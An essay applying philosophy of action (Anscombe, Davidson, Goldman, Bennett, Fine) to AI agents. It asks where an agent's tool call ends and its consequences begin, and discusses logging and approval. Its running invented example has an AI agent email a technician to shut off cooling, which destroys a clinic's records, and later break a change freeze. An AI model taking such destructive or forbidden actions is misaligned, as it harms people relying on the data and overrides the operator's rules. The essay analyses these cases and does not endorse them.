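# Where an AI system's action ends and its consequences begin

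## What an AI agent does and what follows from it

The action boundary is the point in a chain of events where someone's action ends and its consequences begin. For more than half a century, philosophers have disagreed about where it lies, mostly over examples of shooting, poisoning or flipping a switch. The question now also arises for AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that its outputs change things outside the conversation. The word "agent" alone means anyone or anything that acts.

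In an invented example, an AI agent does routine office work for a company that stores data for other organisations. On Monday it calls a tool named `send_email` to ask a technician to switch off the cooling in a server room. On Tuesday the technician does so. On Thursday the disks in the room fail, and a clinic loses the records it kept there. The company will want to know what its AI agent did. "It sent an email" is plainly true. People might also say "it shut down the cooling" or "it destroyed a clinic's records", but those events came one and three days after the email, and both depended on the technician's decision.

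### From tokens to failed disks

A language model produces its output in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Monday's email might have taken 128 of them. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, the software picks one, and that token joins the input for the next step. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, represents each output as a sequence of tokens and defines each token's history as the task so far plus the earlier tokens in the same output.

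Together these tokens form a tool call, a structured output that consists of a tool name and arguments and that surrounding software executes for the model. The name here is `send_email`, and the arguments are the technician's address and the message. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), which sets out a training recipe for tool-using models, defines the probability of a tool call as a product. For Monday's call it comes to this:

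P(call) = P(`send_email` | history) × P(address | history, `send_email`) × P(message | history, `send_email`, address)

The call is thus one choice among all possible pairs of tools and arguments, and also a series of smaller choices, each depending on the ones before it.

At this stage no email has been sent. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says of its Claude models that the model "never runs anything on its own". In the most common arrangement, the company's own application reads the name and the arguments, runs the operation and passes the result back. The model receives a description of the tool and later a result, but never the code that runs the operation. Whether `send_email` transmits the message, holds it for review or writes it to a test log therefore depends on the company's programmers, and the model's output could be the same in all three cases. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes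 the same division of labour. The application sends the model a request with a list of tools, receives a tool call, executes code, returns the output, and gets back either a final answer or more calls. One sample answer in that guide includes the words "I've sent that email to Bob", which, like ordinary speech, leaves out the software that sent it.

More parties may be involved between the call and its execution. The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting models to tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that the model selects a tool, a client program sends the request, and a server executes it. It also recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. For example, somebody at the office may have approved Monday's email before the technician saw it.

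The message then has to reach the technician. A success result usually means only that a mail server accepted the message, which may still end up in a spam folder. If it arrives, the technician reads it and decides whether to act on it. The application's code runs any valid call it receives, but the technician can ignore the request, ask the reason for it or check what the room contains. An intermediary is a person whose own conduct comes between an AI agent's output and the effect, as the technician's does here. Once the technician complies, the remaining steps are physical: the room warms up, the disks overheat and the records disappear. The example leaves open how much the technician knew about the disks because some answers to the boundary question depend on it.

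### Doing one thing by doing another

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* retells Elizabeth Anscombe's standard example of an action with layers. A man operates a pump by moving his arms up and down. He supplies a house with water by operating the pump, and because the water contains poison, he poisons the people who live there by supplying it. The relation runs only one way, so he does not pump by poisoning them.

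Monday's chain has the same form. The AI agent got the cooling switched off by asking the technician, asked the technician by sending an email, and sent the email by calling `send_email`. But the links are of different kinds. *Act individuation and basic acts* (2004), a seminar handout, summarises the philosopher Alvin Goldman's classification of such links. Some are causal, as when flipping a switch makes a light go on, so the person who flipped it has turned on the light. Others rest on convention, as when a wave of the hand counts as a greeting. The tool call caused an email to go out, while sending its words counted as a request because of how people use language in offices. The link from the request to the cooling is also causal, but it passes through the technician's decision, and the light-switch example has no such step.

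Philosophers call an action basic if the agent does it directly, not by doing something else. Arthur Danto, who did much to start this debate, held that if an agent did everything by doing something else, the beginning of action would be "logically out of reach". Small (2018), in *Basic Action and Practical Knowledge*, prefers a version of the argument about know-how. Someone may know that one makes a Gibson by mixing a Martini and adding a cocktail onion, but this knowledge is useless if they can't mix a Martini. Knowing how to do C by doing B helps only if one can do B, so the series has to end in something one can simply do.

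The phrase "by doing something else" is ambiguous, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three readings. An action is causally basic if no other action causes it. It is basic with respect to know-how if there is no other action by which the agent knows how to do it, and teleologically basic if no other action is the agent's means to it. A baseball pitch may be basic in one sense but not another. Many pitchers could not move their hands in just that way except by throwing a ball, so the pitch may be basic with respect to know-how. It is not teleologically basic, because the pitcher moves the hand in order to pitch.

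Philosophers also disagree about how large a basic action can be. Danto and Donald Davidson confined basic actions to bodily movements, such as raising an arm. Small reports that others include skilled performances, such as tying a shoelace or typing a word.

### Candidates for an AI agent's basic action

Goldman's definition of a basic act does not apply directly to software. For Goldman, a kind of act is basic if the agent can typically perform it at will without knowing specifically what causes bring it about, and a particular basic act must also be intentional. Whether language models have intentions is disputed. A less demanding test avoids that dispute by picking out the output that the AI agent produces as a means to something further, without producing a smaller output as a means to it.

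The smallest candidate for an action is the token. A language model does everything by producing tokens, and it has no smaller output. Some training methods treat each token as an action. *SeeUPO* (2026) contrasts two forms of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward: in token-level training the action is the next token, and in sequence-level training it is the whole response. But a token rarely serves a purpose by itself. The fragment "cool" in Monday's message makes no request and reaches no one on its own. Helen Steward, whom Small quotes, says that when we type, we choose the words while our fingers "just get on with the job by themselves", and the relation between a message and its tokens looks similar. *Stratagem* (2026), a paper on training models through games, gives engineering reasons for preferring a larger unit. The reward usually arrives only at the end, so it is hard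 to tell which of thousands of tokens led to it, and a meaningful step of reasoning spans many tokens. The method therefore treats a complete response as the action.

The token does not qualify on the causal reading either. Each token becomes part of the input from which the model computes the next, so if producing a token is an action, earlier actions help to cause every token after the first.

Most work on AI agents treats the tool call, or something close to it, as the action. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) distinguishes actions, which are the operations that face the environment, from the reasoning that the model writes around them. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, divides a model's outputs into text and actions, with the actions usually enclosed in special markers. The main argument for choosing the tool call is that it is the smallest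 output that the surrounding software will execute. It is also the smallest that a person can sensibly approve or refuse.

Training is another reason, at least for some tools. Anthropic publishes fixed formats for common operations such as running shell commands and editing files, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs that use them. Claude uses these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job, which is close to what philosophers call a skill. Claude knows a company's own `send_email` tool only from a short description, so its use of that tool is less like a skill. Two calls with the same form may therefore differ in how basic they are as know-how.

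The cooling example shows a weakness in the survey's division between text and action. The survey defines text as output for people or machines to interpret "without directly altering the external state". If the AI agent had made its request in a chat window that the technician was reading, the request would have been text, not an action on the environment. The technician would still have gone to the same room on Tuesday, and the same disks would have failed. The two cases differ only in which piece of software carries the words. A list of an AI agent's tool calls therefore records what software executed for it, but may omit other ways it changed the world.

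A shell script is a larger candidate for the basic action. One tool call can carry a whole program, and OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a system in which the model writes JavaScript that calls other tools, several at once if needed, with loops and conditions. A single script could send the cooling request to forty technicians. The model would produce one output and exercise no further judgement while the loop ran, which is a good reason to regard writing the script as the basic action and sending the forty emails as something the AI agent does by writing it. OpenAI's format records both levels, since each nested call carries the identifier of the program that made it. For approval, however, OpenAI prefers the smaller unit, the individual call. It recommends direct calls by default for writes and for anything sensitive, to "preserve a clear authorization boundary", and it tells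 developers to check the arguments and permissions of each call even when a program makes it.

The last candidate for a basic action is an instruction to a sub-agent. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes a sub-agent as an isolated instance of Claude that has its own context window, takes a task, does the work and returns only the result. It can hold different permissions from the instance that started it. If the office AI agent had told a sub-agent to get the cooling switched off, and the sub-agent had emailed the technician, the main agent would have done nothing after giving the instruction and might never have seen the email. This is a reason to count the instruction as basic. But the sub-agent chooses its own means, which makes the instruction seem less like moving a finger and more like Monday's email to the technician. The answer also depends on what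 counts as the agent. If the company's whole installation is one AI agent, the instruction is internal, rather like a note to oneself, and the agent's first action on the outside world is again a tool call.

The tool call is the best candidate of the four for a general unit of action. A token is too small to be a means to anything. A script reaches the outside world as the content of a tool call, and an instruction to a sub-agent leaves the choice of tool calls to another instance. The tool call is least suitable as a unit when one call sets off many others, because the model makes one choice but many calls are executed.

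### The objection that every action divides further

Michael Thompson argued in *Life and Action* (2008) that it is hopeless to search for a basic action, one that has no further action as its means. When someone pushes a stone along a path from α to ω, they first push it to β, the halfway point, because they are pushing it to ω. On the way to β they must push it to γ, halfway to β, and the same reasoning applies. The first part of every such action is itself an intentional action and a means to the whole, so one never reaches a basic action. Other philosophers divide the time instead of the path, to extend the argument to almost any action that takes time.

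Douglas Lavin added a second difficulty in *Must There Be Basic Action?* (2012). A basic action takes time, so it must consist of smaller events. By definition, the agent does not perform the action by doing those smaller things. They merely happen, which makes the agent something like a bystander to the progress of their own action.

In *Basic Activity*, Hornsby answers Thompson that the person pushing the stone may have no idea where a random point on its path is, and so does not intentionally push the stone to that point. An arbitrary stretch of activity is not a separate action, just as an arbitrary volume within a bottle of liquid is not a separate object. She also insists that an agent who always had to do something else first could never get started. Small concedes more to Thompson and Lavin, accepting that their arguments undermine the usual picture of skill as an automatic base underneath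 deliberate action. But Small holds that intentional action is impossible without some kind of basic action, and concludes that the picture of skill has to change.

For a language model, Thompson's division stops at the single token. An email of 128 tokens can be halved seven times before reaching one token, and half a token is not an output. Lavin's difficulty fits the case better. If no single token is something the AI agent does for a purpose, then a tool call consists entirely of things that merely happen. Anyone who wants a theory of what makes the call an action has to address this difficulty, but a company can choose where to place an approval step without doing so, because its software can hold back a tool call whichever theory is right.

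### How many actions there are and where an action ends

Monday's email raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first, the question of action individuation, is how many actions there were. The AI agent called a tool, sent an email, asked a technician for something and got the cooling switched off, which could be four actions or one action with four descriptions. The second question is when what the AI agent did ended. On the narrow view it was over on Monday, while on the extended view it may have lasted until the effects occurred.

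Deciding how many actions there were does not settle when they ended. Someone who counts one action may hold that it ended with the tool call, or that it went on until the disks failed. Someone who counts four may think all of them were over on Monday, or that each ended at a different time.

The confusion is understandable, because arguments about how many actions occurred often assume something about how long an action lasts. *Act individuation and basic acts* gives a clear example. Pulling a trigger seems to take a moment, while killing the victim seems to take longer. Things that differ in any property cannot be identical, so the pulling and the killing must be two actions. This argument assumes that the killing continued after the finger stopped moving. A philosopher who thinks the killer had finished by then will reject that premise and still count one action.

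Anyone who permits an AI agent to use `send_email` needs to know whether the permission covers only the sending or also what recipients do at the agent's request. The designer of an impact penalty, an amount subtracted from an AI system's reward for changing the world more than its task needs, has to decide whether to penalize the agent for Thursday's disk failure or only for Monday's message. A court that assigns liability must decide whether to attribute the clinic's loss to what the agent did or to what the technician did afterwards. Action theory alone will not settle this. *Philosophy of action applied to ethics and law* (Hornsby, 1998) points out that negligence and strict liability make people answer for effects even when nothing they did was intentional.

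## Whether an action ends with the agent's output or with its effects

The narrow view, that an action ends with the agent's own output, owes much to Anscombe's discussion of a man working a pump. In *Intention* (1957), she asked whether the man, who moves his arm, operates the pump, replenishes the water supply and poisons the household, performs four actions or one. *Actions and Other Events* (Pfeifer, 1989) quotes her answer that his only distinct action is moving his arm up and down. The other three are further descriptions of that movement. Each depends on wider circumstances than the one before, but requires nothing more of the man. A description of his action can therefore mention deaths that occur days after he stopped pumping.

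Davidson reached a similar position by asking what separates people's actions from things that merely happen to them. *Agency* (Davidson, 1971) considers several ways to spill coffee. Someone who deliberately tips out a cup of coffee, believing it holds tea, does not spill the coffee intentionally. The spill is still their action, because it is the same act as emptying the cup, which they meant to do. If someone else jogs their hand, the spill is not their action. Davidson concludes that a person is the agent of an event when at least one description of what they did makes it intentional. The action's effects only provide further ways to describe the same event. George's *Action, Behavior, and Bodily Movement* quotes the essay's best-known lines: "We never do more than move our bodies; the rest is up to nature."

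An AI agent has no body to move, and the nearest counterpart to a bodily movement is the tool call. On Davidson's view, the AI agent in the cooling example would have done no more than make Monday's call, and the rest was up to the mail server, the technician and the heat. The technician fits badly in that list, since a person making a decision is not "nature" in the way that heat is. But whether another person's free choice ends an action is a separate question from whether effects in general do.

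### Nothing left for the agent to do

Davidson's main argument for the narrow view concerns a queen who kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. Once her hand has moved, he thinks it absurd to suppose that she still has something to do. Her work is done, and "it only remains for the poison to do its." An action is something an agent does, and after pouring the poison, the queen does nothing more to bring about the king's death. So whatever action the killing was, it ended when she finished pouring.

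The case for ending an action with the agent's output is stronger if the agent dies before the effects occur. Bennett's *Shooting, Killing, and Dying* (1973) describes a duel at dawn in which A shoots B, who dies of the wound at dusk. If A drops dead just as the bullet enters B's body, A clearly does nothing to B later in the day. But if killing B was A's action, and the killing lasted until dusk, then A seems to have kept acting after his own death. Philosophers call this the problem of the acting dead.

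If effects fall outside an action, bodily movements may too, since they are also effects. Hornsby argued for this in *Actions* (1980). To raise an arm is, roughly, to cause it to go up. If causation always links two separate events, then the raising causes the rising and must come before it, somewhere inside the body. Hornsby identified the raising with the agent's trying to move, so on her account the man at the pump acts slightly before his arm moves.

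This boundary seems to make actions invisible, which is awkward because people ordinarily think they can see one another act. Steward (2000), in *Do actions occur inside the body?*, accepts that many actions are bodily movements in a special sense, and that all actions are tryings, but denies that they are internal. She distinguishes the causes of a bodily movement from the causing of it, and identifies the action with the causing. Hornsby (2012), in *Actions and Activity*, rejects the assumption about events behind her earlier arguments. She now describes raising an arm as an activity that the person engages in for exactly as long as the arm is going up.

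For an AI agent, Hornsby's early boundary would fall in the model's computation before the first token of the call. A log of tool calls would then contain only the first effects of actions. Her later position is easier to apply, since it treats producing the call as an activity that lasts from the first token to the last. Davidson's boundary, at the movement of the body, is no longer standard either. *Are actions bodily movements?*, which defends it, acknowledges that it has fewer adherents now than in the late twentieth century.

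### The argument from time

On the extended view, an action includes some of its effects and lasts until they occur. The main argument for this view is that the narrow view gets the time of some actions wrong. Suppose the man pumps on Monday and the household dies on Thursday.

1. The man pumped on Monday.
2. He killed the household by pumping, and on the narrow view the killing was the pumping.
3. So he killed the household on Monday.
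4. So on Wednesday, with everyone in the house still alive, he had already killed them.

Bennett reports that Judith Jarvis Thomson, in "The Time of a Killing" (1971), held that no short answer to exactly when the killer killed the victim is fully satisfactory. In the duel, saying that A killed B "at dawn" suggests that B died at dawn, while "at dusk" suggests that A did something at dusk. People do sometimes say that a killer "has killed" a victim who is still alive, but Thomson dismissed this as "the 'Hollywood' use of language". She also objected to Davidson's remark that Hamlet, who kills the king after the king's plot has fatally wounded him, avenges his own murder. The murder must then have already taken place, and Thomson was reluctant to accept that Hamlet fought a sword fight after it.

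The same difficulty arises with verbs other than "kill". If a doctor injects a slow-acting drug on Monday and the patient does not improve until Thursday, the doctor has not cured the patient by Monday evening. Many verbs name both something an agent does and a resulting change, and people resist using the past tense of such a verb until the change has happened. "Disable" and "delete" are two such verbs, and they are common in descriptions of what software does.

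The extended view avoids the problem by treating the killing as a longer event. According to Ulatowski's *How Many Theories of Act Individuation Are There?* (2008), Thomson and Irving Thalberg hold that some acts are sequences of causally related events that include both a bodily action and some of its effects. On this view, the killing of the household runs from Monday to Thursday, so nobody has to say that the man had killed people who were still alive.

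Carl Ginet worked out a more detailed version in *On Action* (1990). He puts a mental exertion at the centre of every action, and this exertion has a characteristic feel of being one's own doing. Most actions that people talk about also include layers of consequence or circumstance around it. Ginet's argument relies partly on the word "by". If someone did one thing by doing another, and the other was an action, he thinks the first was an action too. The man killed the household by moving his arm, and moving his arm was an action, so the killing was also an action, and the deaths are part of it as its outer layer.

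### Whether an event can become a killing later

Bennett defends the narrow view against the argument from time by denying step 3 as people naturally understand it. In his view, A performed one action at dawn, which was a shooting at first and became a killing at dusk. At noon, the event that people would later call "the killing of B" had already occurred, but it was not yet a killing. So at noon A had nothing left to do, although he had not yet killed B.

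Bennett argues that an event can gain new properties after it is over, because things often acquire relational properties after they have ceased to exist, as a man may become notorious after his death. He calls such properties of an event its delayed characteristics, and gives examples other than killings. Wagner's mother gave birth to the composer of *Parsifal* in 1813. That description did not fit the birth until Wagner composed the opera, around 1880, but the birth still ended in 1813. Similarly, a poet submits the winning entry to a competition some time before it wins.

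Bennett also finds support in legal practice. If A shoots B, the authorities charge A with assault, and when B dies they change the charge to homicide. On Bennett's account, they do so because an action A completed before the first charge has since become the cause of a death.

Critics have raised three objections. The first is that the shooting never acquired a new property. If it was the cause of B's death, it was the cause from the start, although nobody could know this until B died. Second, Lawrence Lombard objects that Bennett confuses "unless" with "until". There cannot be a killing unless there is a death, but it does not follow that there cannot be a killing until there is a death. Third, Mossel argued in a 2001 article that Bennett only postpones the problem, because once B has died, it becomes true that A killed him at dawn, hours before his death.

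The first two objections do not help the extended view. The shot was over at dawn, whether it became a killing at dusk or had been one since dawn, so the dispute is about when a description became true, not when the action ended. Mossel's point is stronger, because "A killed B at dawn" sounds wrong when B lived until dusk. But the *Parsifal* example suggests that the sentence is misleading rather than false. Someone who says that the composer's mother gave birth to him in 1813 implies nothing about when he composed the opera. "Killed" differs only in that a single word covers both the early event and the late one. Bennett allows that "at dawn" can be the correct answer for someone who knows that B took hours to die.

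We can also respect the ordinary use of "kill" without making the action longer. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka argued in 1975 that "Smith killed Jones at time t" is true only if t covers both what Smith did and Jones's dying. If Smith fired on Saturday and Jones died on Sunday, Smith killed Jones during the weekend. This limits how precisely the sentence can date the killing, but the shooting still took a moment. The rule has odd results when the delay is long. If the bullet lodges in Jones's brain and kills him ten years later, Smith killed him "during the last decade".

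Much of this debate relies on judgments about which sentences sound right, and there is reason to be careful with those judgments. Ulatowski tested the related question of how people count actions and found that their intuitions seemed to depend on whether the consequences were good or bad. If intuitions about how long an action lasts vary in the same way, people might treat Monday's email as part of a longer action when a clinic loses its records, but not when the shutdown saves the company money.

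### Why the waiting should count as acting

Defenders of the extended view have to explain why something that consists mostly of waiting is an action. The man at the pump may be asleep for most of the time between Monday and Thursday, while the poison takes effect. Thalberg replied that not every action involves activity on the agent's part. This removes the contradiction in calling the inactive days part of an action, but it doesn't explain what those days and the pumping have in common that makes them both part of one.

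One of Ginet's two reasons is that an agent can intend the whole, since a poisoner can intend to kill, not just to pump. But the content of an intention is a description, and the dispute is about which stretch of events that description picks out. Davidson can agree that the man intended to kill the household and still hold that the action he performed with that intention ended on Monday.

Ginet's other reason is that the agent contributed the whole to the world, because the whole would not exist without the agent's act. This test is far too broad. The actual universe includes the man's pumping, and that exact whole would not exist if he had not pumped, so the test would make the entire universe his action.

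Ginet's account avoids killings that come before deaths, but its layers of circumstance create a further problem by making some actions start before the agent does anything. He holds that when a woman jumps further than she ever has before, her action includes all her previous jumps, because they help make that description true. Her action would then have begun with her first jump as a child. Similarly, a swimmer who breaks a world record would have begun doing so before she was born if someone had set an earlier record by then.

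The cooling example raises the same difficulty. When someone votes by raising a hand, Ginet treats the convention that makes this a vote as part of the action. He would therefore have to treat the conventions that made Monday's message a request as part of the AI agent's request. The request would then have begun years before the company installed the agent.

Thomson's version includes effects but not earlier circumstances, so it avoids this result. But it still needs a limit on which effects to include. A man who shifts in his cinema seat might kick the seat in front and provoke a quarrel that ends a couple's marriage. Few people would say that he was still performing an action on the day of the divorce. If the clinic postponed an operation the next month because of its missing records, a defender of the extended view would have to say whether the AI agent's action had lasted until then,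 and why.

### Fine's acts and the process view

Fine (2022), in *Acts and Embodiment*, combines parts of both views. He counts the shooting and the killing as different acts, partly because the shooting might not have killed anyone, whereas an act of killing could not have failed to kill someone. But he dates the killing to the moment the killer pulled the trigger.

Fine treats an act as an object taken together with a property, which he writes b/φ and reads as "b under the description φ". In an act of killing, b might be the shooting and φ the property of causing Jones's death. Three of his rules matter here:

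- b/φ exists if and only if b exists and has the property φ.
- b/φ has the same ordinary properties as b, including its location in time.
- Both b and φ are parts of b/φ.

The construction can be repeated. Let c be the AI agent's production of the tool call, φ₁ the property of sending an email, and φ₂ the property of causing the technician to switch off the cooling. The act of sending is c/φ₁, and the act of disabling the room is (c/φ₁)/φ₂. By the second rule, the disabling occurs at the same time as the sending, and the sending at the same time as c, so all three occur on Monday.

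This account also explains why the extended view is appealing. Jones's death is part of the killing, because it belongs to φ. But Fine distinguishes such "aspectual" parts from component parts, such as the separate steps of a walk. An event lasts as long as its component parts do, and the mistake is to apply that principle to aspectual parts.

Fine's account best explains how the effect can matter to what the act was without making the act last longer, but it leaves some puzzles about time. By the first rule, an act of disabling exists only if the call has the property of causing the shutdown. This raises the question of whether the call already had that property on Monday night, before the technician had decided anything. Bennett and his critics disagree about much the same question. Fine also restricts his answer to acts. He allows that it may be unclear when Smith killed Jones, even though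 it is clear when Smith's act of killing occurred.

*Events, Processes, and the Time of a Killing* offers another compromise, starting from the example of baking a cake. The baker mixes the ingredients and puts the mixture in the oven, where it bakes for another forty minutes. The baking is one process, but the baker is active only in its early stages. Likewise, the killing of the king starts when the queen pours the poison and ends when he dies three days later, but only the first phase is her action. The paper accepts that the queen was killing the king before he died, as a baker may be baking a cake before it is baked, but not that she had killed him before he died.

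The paper lists three common marks of action to show where the agent's phase ends: the agent can control what is happening, makes an effort, and can sensibly be asked for a reason for doing it. None of these applies to the king's organs failing in hospital. The account drops the extended view's claim that the action lasts as long as the process, but keeps the idea that the killing does, which explains why "the killing ended on Monday" sounds wrong.

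### When the AI agent disabled the room

To make the cooling example more exact, suppose that the AI agent completed its call at 10:14 on Monday and that the technician switched off the cooling at 9:30 on Tuesday. The two views give different times for what the AI agent did, depending on the verb:

| Description of what the AI agent did | Narrow view | Extended view |
|---|---|---|
| It called `send_email` | Monday, 10:14 | Monday, 10:14 |
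| It disabled the room | Monday, 10:14, though the description fits only because of Tuesday | Monday, 10:14, to Tuesday, 9:30 |
| It destroyed the clinic's records | Monday, 10:14, though the description fits only because of Thursday | Monday, 10:14, to Thursday |

The narrow view better describes what the AI agent was doing, because the model's output was complete at 10:14 and the company could have deleted the whole installation that evening without affecting anything that followed. The argument from time does show a problem with the verb, since a log entry that read "Monday, 10:14: disabled cooling" would mislead anyone who checked the room on Monday night and found it cold. Bennett handles such cases by separating what was true at the time from what became true later. On this account, the AI agent sent a request at 10:14 on Monday, and that request became a disabling of the cooling at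 9:30 on Tuesday.

A log can follow the same method. The entry for the call should give the time of the call and describe it with a verb that was already accurate then, such as "sent". The shutdown and the disk failure should each have a separate entry, with its own time and a reference back to the call. Someone who prefers the extended view can work out its longer intervals from these entries. If the log instead had a single entry running from Monday to Tuesday, it would not show when the AI agent's output ended, so a reader could not tell that the company had more than 23 hours to stop the shutdown.

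Suppose someone at the company notices the mistake at 9:00 on Tuesday. A message to the technician would save the cooling on either view. On the narrow view, the message would prevent an effect of an action that was already over, while on the extended view it would interrupt an action still in progress, like stopping a builder halfway through a house. Ordinary grammar allows this comparison because, as Hornsby points out, someone can have been doing something without ever having done it, since an activity can have a goal that it fails to reach. But she also requires that the agent be engaged in the activity, and an AI agent whose loop stopped on Monday is no longer engaged in any activity on Tuesday.

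Bennett says that people accept "A is killing B" more readily when the delay is short and when B is certain to die, and the same two factors also affect how natural it sounds to say "it is disabling the room." If the AI agent had called a tool that cut the power three seconds later, nobody would need to distinguish the call from the shutdown. If it had set an automatic timer for 9:30 the next morning, the delay would be long but the result close to certain. With the email, the delay was long and the result was uncertain, since the technician could have refused until the last minute.

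The case is less clear if the AI agent is still running on Tuesday and checking for the technician's reply. Mackie argued in *The Individuation of Actions* (1997) that a man who has sent a paper to his printer is still printing it while he waits, and suggested that the man's control over the printing might explain why. Mossel added that the man must be actively supervising the printing. An AI agent that can still withdraw its request has some control of this kind.

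But being able to stop an effect is not the same as still bringing it about. A gunman standing over his victim could call an ambulance, but he is not still killing the victim merely by standing there. "She is printing a paper" can describe what someone is doing now or a project she has under way, and a project can continue while she does nothing for long periods. At 9:00 on Tuesday, the office AI agent's project may still be under way, although its call ended the day before. A company could record both facts by tracking the task's status separately from each call's.

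Separating the action from its effects also makes it easier to judge what the AI agent does next. Suppose the technician writes at 9:00 to ask whether anyone still uses the disks in the room, and the AI agent reads the question and does nothing. If its action lasts from Monday until the shutdown, the silence is part of that action. On the narrow view, the failure to reply is judged separately, by what the AI agent knew when it read the question, which gave it a reason for doubt that it may not have had when it sent the email.

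## Whether one tool call is one action or many

When the AI agent called `send_email` on Monday, it also sent an email and asked the technician for something. On the coarse-grained view, which Anscombe and Davidson defended, this was one action with many descriptions. On the fine-grained view, calling the tool, sending the email and asking the technician were separate actions, even though the agent did them all with a single call.

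Suppose the technician works for an outside contractor, and the company treats any written request from the AI agent's address as a work order. Suppose also that the company has declared a change freeze for the week, so nobody may order changes to equipment.

### Goldman's tree of actions

Alvin Goldman developed the fine-grained view in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970). "John mowed his lawn" ascribes a property to John, much as "John is six feet tall" does, except that John has this property by doing something. In a passage that Pfeifer reproduces, Goldman defines a particular action as "the exemplifying of a property by an agent at a time". If [x, P, t] stands for agent x's exemplifying property P at time t, the condition for two actions to be identical is:

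[x, P, t] = [y, R, t′] if and only if x = y, P = R and t = t′

An AI agent can call `send_email` without sending an email, as happens when the call ends up in a test log, so calling `send_email` and sending an email are different properties. If different properties mean different actions, the AI agent performed at least two actions on Monday when it called `send_email` and sent an email.

The two are obviously connected, so Goldman needs a relation other than identity to connect them. He calls it generation and distinguishes four kinds:

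- In causal generation, as with the light switch, the second action consists in the agent's causing an effect of the first.
- In conventional generation, a rule says that the first action, done in certain circumstances, counts as the second. A driver's putting an arm out of the window generates signalling for a turn.
- In simple generation, the circumstances are enough without such a rule or a further effect. If George has just jumped six feet, jumping six feet three inches generates outjumping George.
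- In augmentation generation, the second action is the first with a manner or circumstance added, so its description entails the shorter one. Running a mile generates running a mile at eight miles an hour, if that was the runner's speed.

Goldman draws the actions as a tree with a basic action at the root. For Monday's email, the tree might look like this:

- calling `send_email`
  - sending an email (causal: the call made the mail server transmit the message)
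    - sending an email to an outside contractor (augmentation)
    - issuing a work order (conventional: the company's rule about written requests)
      - breaking the change freeze (simple: the freeze was in force)
      - causing the shutdown (causal: the technician complied)

The word "by" connects each action to the actions through which it was done. The AI agent broke the freeze by issuing a work order, and issued the work order by sending an email. Actions on separate branches are not connected in this way. The freeze prohibited the ordering of changes, so the AI agent had broken it on Monday regardless of what the technician did next. If the technician had refused, the tree would not include the shutdown, but it would still include the breach.

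The freeze is a rule, but it only forbids work orders and does not make them count as anything. The fact that it is in force is therefore a circumstance, like George's six-foot jump, and the breach is not a case of conventional generation. The label matters little, because *Act individuation and basic acts* suggests treating conventional generation as a special case of simple generation.

The tree does not determine when the AI agent caused the shutdown. In *Action and Crime* (1994), Goldman sees no obstacle to saying that a killing takes place only while the killer is moving, even if the killing and the movement are counted as separate actions.

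### Goldman's arguments for counting several

One of Goldman's main arguments relies on "by" working in only one direction. In his example, Jasper checkmates his opponent by moving his queen, and gives the opponent a heart attack by checkmating him. If giving the heart attack were the same action as moving the queen, Jasper would move his queen by checkmating his opponent, which is the wrong way round. Similarly, the AI agent caused the shutdown by issuing a work order. If causing the shutdown and calling `send_email` were one action, the agent would have called `send_email` by issuing a work order, but it issued the work order by calling `send_email`.

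Goldman also argues from effects. Suppose Ned's piano playing puts Dolly to sleep and wakes Molly. His playing caused Molly to wake, but it seems false that his putting Dolly to sleep did, since nothing about Dolly affected Molly. Playing the piano and putting Dolly to sleep therefore differ in a property, so they must be different actions.

A parallel argument starts from causes. John is tense after a quarrel and answers the phone with a very loud "hello". His tension partly explains why he said it loudly, but he would have said "hello" anyway. An AI agent's mistakes often have this structure. Suppose the AI agent wrote to the contractor only because an old staff directory still listed the contractor's technician. With a current directory, it would have sent the same request to an employee. The outdated entry was a cause of its emailing an outside contractor, but apparently not of its sending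 an email.

Adverbs create similar differences. In another of Goldman's examples, a spy identifies himself by saying an agreed phrase about coming to pick up the garbage. He says it openly but signals secretly, so Goldman concludes that saying the phrase and signalling can't be the same action.

### Replies from the coarse-grained view

Critics often complain that Goldman counts more actions than necessary. Michael Moore, whose book *Act and Crime* defends the coarse-grained view in criminal law, remarked that on the fine-grained view even lazy people perform a great many actions. He also objected that if John kisses Mary tenderly on the cheek, he has kissed her only once.

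Goldman has good answers to both remarks. How busy someone is depends on effort and attention, not on how many actions they perform. There was only one kissing, because kissing tenderly and kissing on the cheek are different kinds of action, each with one instance. Similarly, Monday's tree contains six actions but only one sending of an email.

Descriptions of the person acted on are harder to handle. If Mary is both John's wife and Trudy's mother, John's kissing his wife and his kissing Trudy's mother might count as two actions. Goldman mentions Jaegwon Kim's solution, which is to identify the people and things involved regardless of how anyone describes them. But then, if the technician is the contractor's employee, emailing the technician and emailing the contractor's employee are a single action, even though a company's rule may mention only one of these descriptions.

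An action can have a property under one description and lack it under another. *Actions* (2011), a blog post on Anscombe, quotes her example from *Intention* of a man sawing a plank. He is also sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks and making a squeaky noise, and he may know that he is doing one of these things without knowing that he is doing another. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Oedipus, who intentionally struck a man and unintentionally struck his father with the same blow. In "Under a Description" (1979), Anscombe denied that the phrase introduces additional entities called actions-under-descriptions, and held that the various descriptions are true of a single action.

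Pfeifer applies this idea to causes and effects. If Donald kills Alvin by pulling a trigger, "Donald's killing Alvin caused the gun to fire" sounds false. Pfeifer holds that it is true but useless as an explanation, because the action made the gun fire by being a pull of the trigger, not by being a killing. When people say what caused something, they usually also mean to explain it, and an explanation depends on the words used. But people can correctly identify a cause without being able to explain its effect. For example, people who had never seen a gun might pull the trigger, hear the bang and correctly report that the pull caused the bang, although they knew of no general connection between triggers and noise.

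On this account, Ned's putting Dolly to sleep did cause Molly to wake, because putting Dolly to sleep and playing the piano were the same action. Goldman would object that this sounds false, and that the simplest explanation is that it is false. But Pfeifer's distinction offers another explanation without assuming the coarse-grained view, so the argument from effects is inconclusive. The same method works for the spy, whose action was open when described as a remark and secret when described as a signal.

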